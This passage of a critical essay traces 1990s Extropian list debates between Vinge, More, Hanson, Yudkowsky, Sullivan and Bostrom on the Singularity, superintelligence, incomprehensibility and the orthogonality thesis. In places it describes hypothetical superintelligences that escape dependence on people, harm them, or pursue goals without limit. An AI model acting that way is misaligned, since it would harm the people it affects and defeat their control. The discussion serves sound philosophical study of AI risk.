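More accepted that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that machines would then quickly surpass that level, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves much smarter. Using Vinge's example of a dog that thinks fast but still can't play chess, he argued that a fast human-level machine would still have a limited imagination and would still have to wait for the results of experiments. Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation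 of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity.

If he was right, people would have a much better chance of keeping up, because they could correct their forecasts along the way. Suppose the change consists of ten steps, and a forecaster who has seen the previous step has a 90 per cent chance of predicting the next one. If the steps come a year apart, she is usually right about the year ahead. If all ten come in one week, she has to predict the whole series in advance, and her chance of getting every step right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

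Vinge later made a similar distinction in notes he added to his essay in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He contrasted a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more. He thought people could plan and experiment during a soft takeoff, but that a hard one would be very difficult to plan for. In the 1998 discussion, he had rated a very hard takeoff the most likely future. He thought the second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage such complex software.

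More's argument is strongest for the early stages, when people still own the factories and the bank accounts. Replying to Benford, who had said something similar, Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and no longer depend much on people. In *Singularity Analysis*, a long response to the debate, Yudkowsky (1998) objected instead that a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities. For example, it could think about a chess move as a champion does and also check a million positions almost instantly. A machine that matched people at everything would therefore already be well ahead of them.

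Even so, Yudkowsky called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised, because cognitive science could in principle settle it. He even suggested an argument in More's favor, that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds tend to get stuck at about our level. He then gave reasons against this, but repeatedly said that More could be right.

### "Qualitatively less understandable"

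Vinge answered these objections by restating his position. He said that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept progressing for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much weaker than "completely unknowable", since an advance can be harder to understand than the steam engine and still be fairly easy to understand.

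Vinge also described a superhuman being that people could understand quite well. Most of the human mind's work is unconscious. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than ours, which made decisions using the results of vast amounts of unconscious work. To us it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he had found this idea more and more plausible over the previous five or ten years, but in the same reply he wrote that his intuition still made him support the strong version of the unknowability claim.

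Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message of 7 September, at first found it hard to object much to the weaker wording. He thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that after a billion years of technical progress our descendants might be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this rather than another comparison with evolution. He also raised a couple of objections based on economic growth, which he and Yudkowsky would argue about at length ten years later.

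Vinge did not provide such an analysis. Yudkowsky offered his own instead, but Hanson turned it down because he had focused on Vinge to stop the Singularity from becoming "all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied on 11 September that he thought they disagreed because Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he saw it as an event that would happen to the Earth and that Vinge had merely noticed. He wrote that facts about the Earth were open to discussion, but that they could find out what Vinge meant only if Vinge wanted to spend his time explaining it.

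Both had a point. Whether machines will become superhuman doesn't depend on what Vinge had in mind, so a better argument from someone else ought to count. But a claim has to stay the same long enough for people to criticise it. If each new defender offers a different version of the Singularity, nobody ever has to answer an objection.

On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge's idea was specific enough to hold people's attention, when by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and that Vinge wasn't willing to defend them.

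Hanson's verdict on unknowability seems right. "Qualitatively less understandable" leaves open who would understand less and by how much, so it is hard to think of a discovery that would refute it. He was a little unfair about the rest, since Vinge had named dates in 1993 and suggested signs to watch for in his replies. Vinge thought the Singularity was probably coming if engineers began to grow their largest systems by methods borrowed from biology or if machines caused lasting unemployment, and probably not if large software projects kept failing.

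Vinge later dropped the weaker wording. After retiring from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In a 2008 interview with David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see beyond the event. He also repeated his comparison with a goldfish, which he said could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon.

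### Good and inevitable

Yudkowsky's comment was the most enthusiastic of the thirteen. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He wrote that every civilisation that survives long enough goes through a Singularity, and that ours would too. He answered "Yes" to whether it was really coming and "No" to whether anyone could avoid it. On what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question. He also asked whether it would be a good thing, and answered "Yes".

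He argued for "Mu" on the grounds that people imagine the future by changing a few details of the present. Everything they leave unchanged depends on causes such as evolution and scarce resources, which a superintelligence might remove. He therefore proposed that anyone with a theory about life after the Singularity should be able to explain it to an artificial mind that starts with no human assumptions. This test is useful because it would expose unexamined assumptions in many forecasts, such as the assumption that superhuman beings would want what the forecaster wants.

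His "Yes" to the last question is harder to reconcile with his own advice, because it makes a prediction about minds he had just told others not to make assumptions about. He admitted that he could not model the Singularity and could not be sure, but argued that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is good, and more likely to do it.

Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and that this should make him very careful in judging it. He noticed that Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both a Good Thing and very nearly inevitable, and pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies have relied on the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true. The combination is persuasive because people who doubt that the event is good are told that resistance is useless, while people who doubt that it is coming are tempted to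 believe in it because it would be so good. But neither claim is evidence for the other, and if the outcome is also unknowable, nobody can check whether it would be good.

Vinge added, "But ... sometimes the combo assertion is true!" He advised people to keep comparing events with the scenarios they had imagined. He had reason to apply the warning to himself, because he had argued in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will. But he had never promised that it would be good, and his essay said the posthuman era might be "pretty bad".

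### Universal explainers

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, took Hanson's point about abstraction further. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow any program step by step, so people seem to be universal in this sense. Sullivan argued that a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a computer with more memory or a faster processor differs from a lesser one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He concluded that an open-minded person could understand anything it could do, "given time and data".

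In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong", but added as a compliment that this was far better than being too vague to be wrong. He asked readers to imagine a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states could reproduce. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, so each one would have to stand for 10,000 states. A person could work through the process on paper but could never hold all of it in mind. Carrying out the steps would not mean understanding them, just as a dog trained to move the right tokens around would not know what it was computing.

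The example refutes the idea that a person could understand everything completely, but it is a weaker argument against understanding something roughly. Anyone can say that about half of a million coin tosses will be heads, even though nobody can summarise the exact results in a sentence. Yudkowsky doubted that real superhuman minds would depend on such enormous processes. He suspected that they could write quite short programs too dense for us to grasp, but he was inclined to bet that the behaviour people could observe would follow a few simple rules. He thought humanity's fate depended mostly on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. A person of ordinary intelligence can understand these questions, although Yudkowsky said he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

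The physicist David Deutsch later gave the best-known version of the universality argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argued that humans are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any other mind could. If another mind is faster than ours or has more memory, he thought, we can make up the difference with computers, as we already do with writing. In his view, believing in truths forever beyond human explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural. If he is right, the goldfish comparison fails, because goldfish explain nothing and no mind could understand an explanation that humans couldn't.

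Deutsch's claim goes beyond what the theory of computation can prove. It guarantees that a person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, but not that the person will come to understand them. Even if Deutsch is right, the limits of time and memory may matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a superhuman mind produces 1,000 new ideas a day, and an intelligent person needs a day to learn one. The person could learn any of these ideas, but after a year would know only 365 of the 365,000, or 0.1 per cent.

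The philosopher David Roden (2011) drew a similar distinction in response to Donald Davidson, who had argued that the idea of a way of thinking that nobody could ever translate into our own makes no sense. Roden replied that this shows at most that someone could interpret posthumans in principle, which need not mean that *we* could. He also thought the limit might move, because people who connected their minds to new technologies might come to understand things they couldn't before.

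This is close to Deutsch's answer about computers, and it may well be correct. But it concerns people who already have the technology and something to explain. Deutsch, like Popper, held that nobody can predict the content of knowledge before it is created. Even a universal explainer in 1998 could not have predicted what a superintelligence would discover, and would have had to decide whether to help build one without knowing.

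## The Singularitarian Principles of 2000 and the argument for intelligence

Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence even though he thought they could not foresee what it would discover. His main reason, given in the *Singularitarian Principles*, was that people probably lack the arguments they need to decide what matters, and a more intelligent mind could find them. This reasoning relies on a view of intelligence that dates from 1996.

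### "Smartness"

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians list in November 1996 that his new essay "Staring into the Singularity" was an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". When other subscribers doubted this, he quoted the essay's definition of smartness on 3 December, which called it a measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious once someone has pointed it out, what it can invent and what it can comprehend.

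For example, to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, you can pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A gifted mathematician may find this obvious, but most people don't think of it and find it obvious only once they've seen it. In the same way, a student may understand every line of a long proof that she could never have invented.

Yudkowsky compared these gaps to the one between P and NP, two classes of problems in computer science. Computers can solve problems in P quickly, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, they can quickly check a proposed solution but may have no quick way to find one. For example, most people would need a long search to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they could check in a minute that 89 and 97 do.

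The comparison with P and NP is loose, because those classes concern how work grows as problems get bigger, not what a mind of a fixed size can do. It also supports Yudkowsky's critics more than him, because if a superhuman mind's inventions are like solutions to NP problems, people could check them without being able to find them. To establish that such a mind would be incomprehensible, he needed to show that it would think in different units from ours.

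Yudkowsky called these units "semantic primitives", the things a mind takes in whole. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, the complex structures a mind once built from its primitives become primitives themselves. Ideas it could once only comprehend become obvious in retrospect, and ideas it could once invent become obvious. Learning to read is a small-scale example, since a beginner assembles each word from letters, while a fluent reader sees whole words and assembles sentences. If both can hold four units in mind, the beginner holds four letters and the fluent reader holds four words, or perhaps twenty letters. He imagined a mind that could take in all human knowledge in one flash, as people take in a picture.

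He thought this would be "fairly easy to engineer" with enough computing power, though he didn't explain how a machine would turn structures into primitives. He also said he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds, and he expected "Powers", a name for superhuman minds in Vinge's fiction, to find something better.

Damien Sullivan, one of the doubters, thanked Yudkowsky for distinguishing invention from comprehension, because the distinction let him state his own view exactly. He thought Powers would be vastly better than people at inventing things, but no better at comprehending them. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Programs in the language BlooP can repeat a step only up to a limit set in advance. The language FlooP removes that limit and can compute anything that any computer can. Someone impressed by FlooP's advantage over BlooP might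 expect an even more powerful language, GlooP, to exist, but would be wrong. Sullivan suspected that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake about minds.

Eric Watt Forste objected that Yudkowsky's definition offered a "measure" of smartness without a way to measure it, and suspected that the word covers many separate skills. When people asked Forste to optimise software, he had to ask what they wanted it to be better at, because improving it in one respect usually made it worse in another. Yudkowsky answered that his new computer was still better than his old one. But that comparison is easy only because the new machine was presumably better at nearly everything.

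Yudkowsky soon fell back on a simpler definition, in which one system is smarter than another if it can solve more problems or solve them more elegantly. This still depends on which problems one counts. Suppose Ann can solve 60 problems on a list and Ben can solve 50. If someone adds 20 problems that only Ben can solve, Ben leads by 70 to 60. A superintelligence that outdid people at everything would win on any list, so Forste's objection doesn't undermine the idea of superintelligence. But it makes it harder to rank Socrates against a modern student, as Yudkowsky's later argument required.

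Yudkowsky's later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* instead described intelligence by its effects, as one kind of process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". This description comes closer to answering Forste, because an observer can see what a mind achieves without knowing what it finds obvious.

### Concepts made for balanced forces

In 1998 Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect human concepts to fail. Bostrom had noticed that Hanson and Sandberg expected checks and balances to preserve many different ways of life, while Yudkowsky thought posthuman society could easily collapse into something simple. Yudkowsky replied that it would be either maximally complex or maximally simple. He argued that evolution made people good at noticing small differences between nearly equal rivals, because those differences decided who reproduced, but gave them no reason to notice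 overwhelming forces that never varied. Life can evolve only where forces roughly balance, which is why none evolves inside stars. He concluded that anyone speculating about the world after the Singularity had to "abandon the basic human ontology", the basic concepts people use to sort the world.

He was right that people who have only ever lived among balanced forces shouldn't assume that forces balance everywhere, but that is no reason to expect an extreme. Someone who has never left a temperate country shouldn't assume that the rest of the world is temperate, or that it is all desert or ice.

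In *Singularity Analysis*, written the same year, Yudkowsky named three foundations of human life that a superintelligence would "definitely" remove: evolution, everyday physics, and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). He thought everyday physics was wasteful because a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to work out one simple curve, when those particles could be computing something else. This forecast is surprisingly confident for someone who was telling others to abandon their concepts, and it relies on a human idea of waste.

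### Nine principles

Yudkowsky dated the *Principles* 1 January 2000 but kept changing them. That October, Elaine Walker told the Extropians list that she preferred an older version of More's principles, partly because it was easy to remember "and to chant". Yudkowsky asked what she thought of his own, looked them over and admitted that they needed revision. The surviving long edition dates from April 2001. It mentions the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, so at least some of it was written after the date in its heading.

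In his first draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an exact test that would apply even to an AI Singularitarian. This required so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. He then kept four as definitions and offered the other five as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought. Members were free to reject those five.

| Principle | Type | Main idea |
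|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | Imagining the Singularity changes the people who work towards it |
| Activism | Definitional | Singularitarians act to bring it about |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | It is a natural event that people cause with technology |
| Globalism | Definitional | Singularitarians must be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity |
| Apotheosis | Descriptive | It may offer everyone endless growth |
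| Solidarity | Descriptive | Humanity's best chance of survival is to reach it quickly |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Greater minds may find arguments that people lack |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each Singularitarian pursues it as a personal goal, under nobody's authority |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians don't try to stop others from developing technology |

None of the nine principles is called rationality, although More had made "Rational Thinking" an Extropian principle in 1998. Yudkowsky put his advice about reasoning under other headings.

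Under the principle of Singularity, Yudkowsky claimed that people who imagine the most intelligent being they can will start to reshape themselves in its image. He said they could never match it, but they could ask what it would do at points where human instincts lead people astray. Under the principle of Independence, he gave an example in which Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to do the work. Human instinct makes Alice a patron, who deserves gratitude, and Carol a subordinate, who owes obedience. But if all three want the Singularity, each is using the others to reach a personal goal, and none owes the others gratitude or obedience. Yudkowsky added that it remained to be seen how well this would work in practice.

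This exercise can help people act on standards they already accept. A man who knows that he clings to failing projects may find it easier to drop one if he asks what a mind without that weakness would do. But the imagined mind has only his own knowledge, so if he wrongly believes that rational beings ignore their feelings, he will imagine a superintelligence that does the same and copy the mistake with more confidence.

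Under Ultratechnology, Yudkowsky ruled out mysticism. "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology," he wrote, whereas chanting a spell is magic. He didn't object in principle to anything that worked. He said he would use a magical ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one, but judging from history, he didn't expect to. That is a sensible attitude to evidence, but he also had a public image to protect. He wrote that people who identified the Singularity with Armageddon could still be Singularitarians, as long as they kept quiet about it and didn't let it affect the engineering. A pancritical rationalist would object that keeping a belief quiet shields it from criticism.

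In the same principle, Yudkowsky insisted that greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware and that a new personal philosophy, however brilliant, didn't count. By this standard, learning to reason well could help people build a superhuman mind but couldn't make their own minds superhuman.

### The argument for intelligence

Under Intelligence, Yudkowsky quoted Vinge on the failure of extrapolation and then looked back through history. Could an ape have understood a Neanderthal? Could a hunter-gatherer have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the 1800s? One can set out his argument in five steps:

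1. Earlier minds lacked arguments that now seem decisive. So did each person's past self. Yudkowsky wrote that without what he had learned in the previous five years he would "get everything wrong".
2. Nothing suggests that this process has just ended, so people today probably lack some decisive arguments too.
3. The missing arguments may concern the most basic questions, including what people should choose and why.
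4. More intelligent minds are better at finding such arguments.
5. People should therefore value greater intelligence above any doctrine they now hold, and try to create it.

He called this priority "the sovereignty of intelligence". He believed there was at least one equally deep argument he did not yet know, and gave this as his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian.

He also thought that anyone who argued against the sovereignty of intelligence conceded the point by doing so. He wrote that they admit their argument "would have been wrong" in every earlier age that hadn't yet invented it. This confuses an argument being wrong with nobody having thought of it yet. Germs caused disease in 1500, even though nobody then could have given a good argument that they did. People who argue do admit that thinking is useful, but they don't have to admit that more intelligence matters more than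 anything else.

The history is a better reason to expect missing arguments, but much of it concerns knowledge rather than intelligence. In another message to the Extropians list, Sullivan pointed out that a child from a few thousand years ago would presumably be no different from children raised today. If so, Socrates lacked the arguments of the 1800s because nobody had worked them out, not because he had a worse brain. Yudkowsky's past self is an even clearer case, since he had roughly the same brain five years earlier. He had learned some things since then, but under Ultratechnology he had refused to count that as greater intelligence. Only the comparisons between species support his claim that a better mind is needed, and we have no arguments from apes to compare with human ones.

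He was also about twenty when he first published the *Principles*. People learn an unusual amount between fifteen and twenty, so those years are a poor guide to how much a careful adult still has to learn.

None of this refutes the second step, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had found the last important argument just before 2000. But the same evidence supports giving ordinary minds more time, better education and more criticism, as well as building superhuman ones.

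### Deference or caution

Even if people lack decisive arguments, they can't work out what to do from that fact alone. A hiker who discovers her map is unreliable should slow down. She should follow a stranger only if she has some reason to think the stranger knows the way and is going where she wants to go.

Suppose that people choose rightly in 60 per cent of the hardest cases and that a superintelligence would know the right choice in 90 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that it uses this knowledge to do what is right, and assume that otherwise it never does. Handing over the decision makes a right choice more likely only if

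0.9 × *q* > 0.6

which means that *q* must be greater than two thirds. Greater intelligence raises the 0.9, but whether it also raises *q* is a separate question. In 1996 Yudkowsky had told Forste that smartness is the ability to solve a problem, while ethics asks which problem to solve. In the *Principles* he called intelligence "the essence of morality", and he thought that a superintelligent mind would probably be super-ethical too.

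Deferring to smarter minds is fairly safe when a question can wait. When someone on the list accused Yudkowsky of Singularity-worship, he replied that he had only been trying to end an unnecessary discussion, because reviving frozen people was "a job for the Powers", or at least for smarter humans. Nobody could revive them yet, so leaving the details to later minds did little harm. But people have to decide for themselves whether to create a Power, because no Power exists yet to make that decision.

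Yudkowsky argued for going ahead quickly. Under Solidarity he wrote that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because intelligence "can have conscience". He expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short worldwide war, and he expected many living people to die of old age if superintelligence was delayed. If these forecasts were right, caution would do great harm. But the forecasts came from present-day minds, whose arguments he considered very incomplete. He also suggested that even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating it might still be a goal that all humanity could share, because they would die making "something better". This suggestion relied on his present idea of what is better.

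Under Nonsuppression, he drew a more cautious lesson from human fallibility, writing that people cannot trust themselves to navigate the future without safeguards. He opposed stopping technologies he considered dangerous because he could not presume to know better than the people developing them. The same humility should apply to starting something irreversible, since someone who can't be sure that nanotechnology research is harmful also can't be sure that creating a superintelligence is beneficial.

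The argument for intelligence may seem to undermine itself, because if future arguments could overturn any belief, they could overturn this one. The claim that people lack some important argument holds up well against this objection, since refuting it with an important new argument would show that people had lacked one until then. But the objection does apply to the claim that intelligence should come first, because the missing argument might show that kindness, or the consent of the people affected, should come before intelligence. Taking the possibility of missing arguments seriously should therefore have made Yudkowsky less confident about where they would lead.

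### Recognising better reasoning

People can sometimes recognise that a mind has reasoned well without understanding how it did so. Anyone who can multiply can check a machine's claim that 89 × 97 = 8,633, even if the machine found the factors by a method nobody understands. Sullivan meant this kind of recognition when he told Yudkowsky that people could understand what the Powers invented. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a later critic's post, adds that people can work out what a mathematical model implies even when they cannot picture the model, as they do with quantum physics.

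A track record can extend this trust a little further. If a machine has correctly answered a thousand checkable questions about chemistry, it is reasonable to rely on its next answer about chemistry. But if it then said that humanity's deepest values are mistaken, no calculation could check the claim, and its success in chemistry would not show that it was right about values or that it was being honest. Yudkowsky most wanted a greater mind to reach conclusions of this kind, which people would find the hardest to verify.

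Changes in one's own views are not much better as evidence. Yudkowsky thought his past self had lacked the decisive arguments, but a recent convert to almost any ideology thinks the same. Both judge by the arguments that persuade them now, so it would be strange if they favored their past views. To tell learning from conversion, a person needs a check that doesn't depend on being persuaded, such as whether their predictions come true more often than before.

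### "That's stupid"

Yudkowsky acknowledged that people might call him a fanatic and that he might be one, but he promised not to be a stupid fanatic. He would keep his sense of humour and never excuse "cloudy thinking" because it served the cause. He thought people would find it harder to be stupid if they gave the objection "That's stupid" priority over their ideology, but he wouldn't claim that this made stupidity impossible, "because that would be stupid". He also promised not to put loyalty to any ideology, even one about intelligence, above intelligence itself.

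This rule gives a group an advantage. If a member proposes raising money with an exaggerated claim, another can call the idea stupid without seeming disloyal. But the rule works only when someone notices that an idea is stupid, and an ideology can affect what its followers notice. The Objectivists in More's warning told one another to check their premises, but those who did still found nothing wrong with them.

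Yudkowsky partly admitted this. He wrote that a commitment to intelligence was not enough, because people also needed to be able to perceive intelligence and distinguish it from stupidity. He called this ability a "high art" and left it for "some other page".

One of Yudkowsky's messages from December 1996 shows how easily a person can overestimate their ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. He had told the Extropians that he might not be right, but that if he said they were wrong, they were "almost certainly wrong". He defended this with Sturgeon's Law, the saying that 90 per cent of everything is crap, which he took to mean that any idea of theirs had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong before he even looked at it. But by that reasoning, someone with no ability to judge ideas could call them all wrong without reading them and be right nine times out of ten. Sturgeon's Law would also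 apply to Yudkowsky's criticisms. His better point was that one flaw can destroy an argument that depends on every step, though its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) described his early regard for intelligence as a "happy death spiral", in which admiring something leads a person to believe ever more good things about it. His parents had told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and used this to dismiss his doubts about Judaism. He concluded that they didn't understand intelligence. In his twenties he realised that as a child he could not have been more intelligent than they were. He came to think that they were intelligent people who "used their intelligence only to defeat itself".

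This account is retrospective, and a writer who describes his youthful errors also makes his present self look wiser. Still, it counts against his old safeguard, because it describes intelligent people reasoning badly and shows that he failed as a young man despite watching for the usual signs of fanaticism. He had read enough science fiction to know that he shouldn't put himself at the head of a new world order, and he was careful to call himself stupid too. But he had also become sure, without evidence, that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence, and this belief didn't seem stupid to him at the time.

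## The Meaning of Life FAQ and the belief that smarter minds are better minds

Yudkowsky also had an argument for building a superintelligence that he thought should persuade even people who don't know what is worth doing. He presented it to general readers in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), a web page he updated in 2000. By "the meaning of life" he meant something practical, such as a reason to get up in the morning or a way to tell which choice is intelligent. The page opens by asking about humanity's place in the cosmos and answers that our role is "to become or create our successors".

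### Choosing without knowing what matters

Yudkowsky had already explained the reasoning to the Extropians list in December 1998. In ordinary language, it has five steps:

1. Either something has objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, or nothing does.
2. If nothing does, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another.
3. People can therefore act as if something has value, even though they don't know what it is.
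4. A superintelligence is best placed to find out what it is, and would then act on it.
5. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

This is an expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the probability that something has objective value. Suppose that, if something does, building a superintelligence leads to a world worth 80, and not building one leads to a world worth 30. If nothing does, both worlds are worth 0. Then

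EV(build) = *p* × 80 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 80*p*

EV(don't build) = *p* × 30 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 30*p*

Building the machine is better by 50*p*, which is positive for any *p* above zero, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that nothing matters should build it.

In February 1999 Yudkowsky gave Bostrom a version of the argument in formal notation, written as the reasoning of an AI that starts with no goals. The AI assigns an unknown probability to the statement that at least one goal has value. The opposite statement, that no goal has value, "cancels out" because it makes every option equal. Yudkowsky stressed that the AI acts as if something has value without assuming that it does.

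The cancelling step is valid. A woman choosing between two routes to a concert can ignore the chance that the band has cancelled if both routes would then be equally pointless. But she can't ignore it if one of the routes is dangerous, because she would still rather not die even if there is no concert. The argument therefore depends on the two zeros being correct, meaning that if nothing has objective value, it makes no difference what happens to anyone.

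### What the zeros leave out

Fabulich (1999) attacked this assumption in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a message of 24 March. He pointed out that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities, since a goal may have value to one person and nobody else. He imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI might value this result and he might not, and if value is subjective, both would be right. He would then have a good reason not to support building the AI.

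The calculation changes completely once the zeros go. Suppose that, if nothing has objective value, people would rate the world with the machine at −100, because it may well kill them, and the world without it at 20. If *p* is 0.5, then

EV(build) = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−100) = −10

EV(don't build) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

With these numbers, building is the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.71. People would then have to decide how likely objective value is, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

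Yudkowsky could object that these numbers combine two different things, objective value and what people want. It is hard to weigh one against the other. He could also say that if nothing is right, respecting people's wishes isn't right either. But it isn't wrong, and people who want to go on living don't need an objective justification to act on that wish.

He had relied on his own wishes in the same way. In his December 1998 message he wrote that if morality had no objective answers, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if it did. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to protect her children from a dangerous machine may protect them instead.

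Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich within hours. He said that the part Fabulich had criticised was out of date and that he had separated his design from the idea of objective morality. He said the AI assumed that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI". This may explain how a machine without built-in goals could choose, but it makes Fabulich's worry worse, because other people have even less reason to want a machine built if it looks only for what is most correct to itself.

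### Unknown values can conflict

Even if something does have objective value, not knowing what it is causes a further problem. Suppose it is equally likely that the truth about value favours superintelligence, so that building one is worth 80 and not building one 30, and that it is a grave wrong to create such a powerful mind without the consent of everyone it affects. In the second case, let building be worth −70 and not building 30. Building is then 50 better in the first case and 100 worse in the second, for an average of

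0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

The worlds without value still cancel out, but the argument now tells people not to build.

Blaise Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because they gain everything if God exists and lose little otherwise. Critics replied that a different god might exist and punish people for believing in Pascal's.

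Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence can discover which values are correct and act on them. But it would come too late to help people decide whether to create it, which is also a problem with his argument for intelligence.

The history in the FAQ, like the history in the *Principles*, gives little reason to think that finding out what matters requires a better brain. The FAQ attributes the whole difference between a hunter-gatherer and an "Internet CEO" to knowledge and culture.

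### Bostrom's park benches

The fourth step also assumes that a mind that discovers what is good will do it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom called it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt against its original purpose and choose a worthier one. He thought the tendency to revolt was at most a feature of human psychology, which a machine need not share. His park-bench machine was an example of a mind that would never revolt.

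A machine like this might understand ethics better than any philosopher. It could predict which arguments would persuade people that benches don't matter much, but none of them would give it a reason to stop, because all its reasons are about benches.

Yudkowsky thought he could avoid the problem by giving the AI no initial goals. He told Bostrom that an AI able to reason about goals in general would produce its own. For example, it would work out that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, and so start thinking about the unknown goal. If the programmers also told it to make people happy, its own conclusions could conflict with that instruction. The next day, he added that such an AI could run whether or not morality was objective, so programmers should leave out initial goals for simplicity.

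But a program with no goals in any sense would have no reason to carry out this reasoning. Yudkowsky's would do so because its programmers had built it to look for the most correct option and choose it, which is effectively a goal. They would also have to decide what counts as finding the answer. A machine can check whether it has found the largest prime number below a million because mathematicians have defined "prime", but to check whether it has found what is right, it needs a test of rightness, and writing that test requires a moral judgement. The programmers could instead give it examples of good and bad actions, much as chemists worked out what water is from samples, but they would still have to choose the examples.

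In December 1998 a subscriber called Samael asked what would stop the AI from deciding that life is pointless and turning itself off. "Absolutely nothing," Yudkowsky answered. He considered this an advantage because he thought a machine whose reasoning went wrong would most likely shut down, which engineers call a "fail-safe" design. A shutdown would be safe, but he had no evidence that most errors would lead to one. The machine might instead keep looking for an answer that doesn't exist and use ever more matter to build computers for the search. By 2008 Yudkowsky was making much the same objection to a reader who wanted AIs to have "universal" goals.

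Bostrom suggested a compromise in the February 1999 exchange. Programmers could make respect for human rights one of the AI's fundamental values and leave it completely free to think about morality. If there was an objective morality, the AI should discover it and change its values accordingly. Bostrom was arguing from Yudkowsky's premises, since he himself had written that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values.

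On those premises the compromise is clearly better, because it protects people if nothing has objective value and loses nothing if something does. In the earlier example, suppose respect for human rights raises the value of building in worlds without objective value from −100 to 40. The expected value of building then rises from −10 to 60. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as a "rational outcome of the debate", but much happier if programmers influenced the AI through what it knew. He worried that conflicts between built-in goals and the AI's own conclusions could drive it insane.

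### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom called his general claim the orthogonality thesis. He argued, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. The thesis resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century view that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but can't work out what to want by reason alone.

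Yudkowsky came to agree. His 2008 post *No Universally Compelling Arguments* describes a hypothetical mind that accepts an argument because a particular transistor gives a certain output. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at the right moment and changes the output. The second mind would reject the argument, however good it was. Yudkowsky concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

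Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can reply that a mind like this has a fault. If cruelty is wrong, then a mind that sees no reason to avoid it has missed something, like a mind that rejects a valid proof. Some realists add that anyone who fully understood what agony is like would want to prevent it. A con artist seems to be a counterexample, since he may use his knowledge of what his victims feel to rob them better, but these realists can say that he would stop if he fully understood their distress.

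To defend this reply, a moral realist also has to show that every mind that recognises a moral truth will be moved by it. One can guarantee this by refusing to call a mind intelligent unless it is moved, but then the word no longer describes the ability people were worried about. A machine that can outwit every government on Earth is just as dangerous if we call it unintelligent because it is indifferent to suffering.

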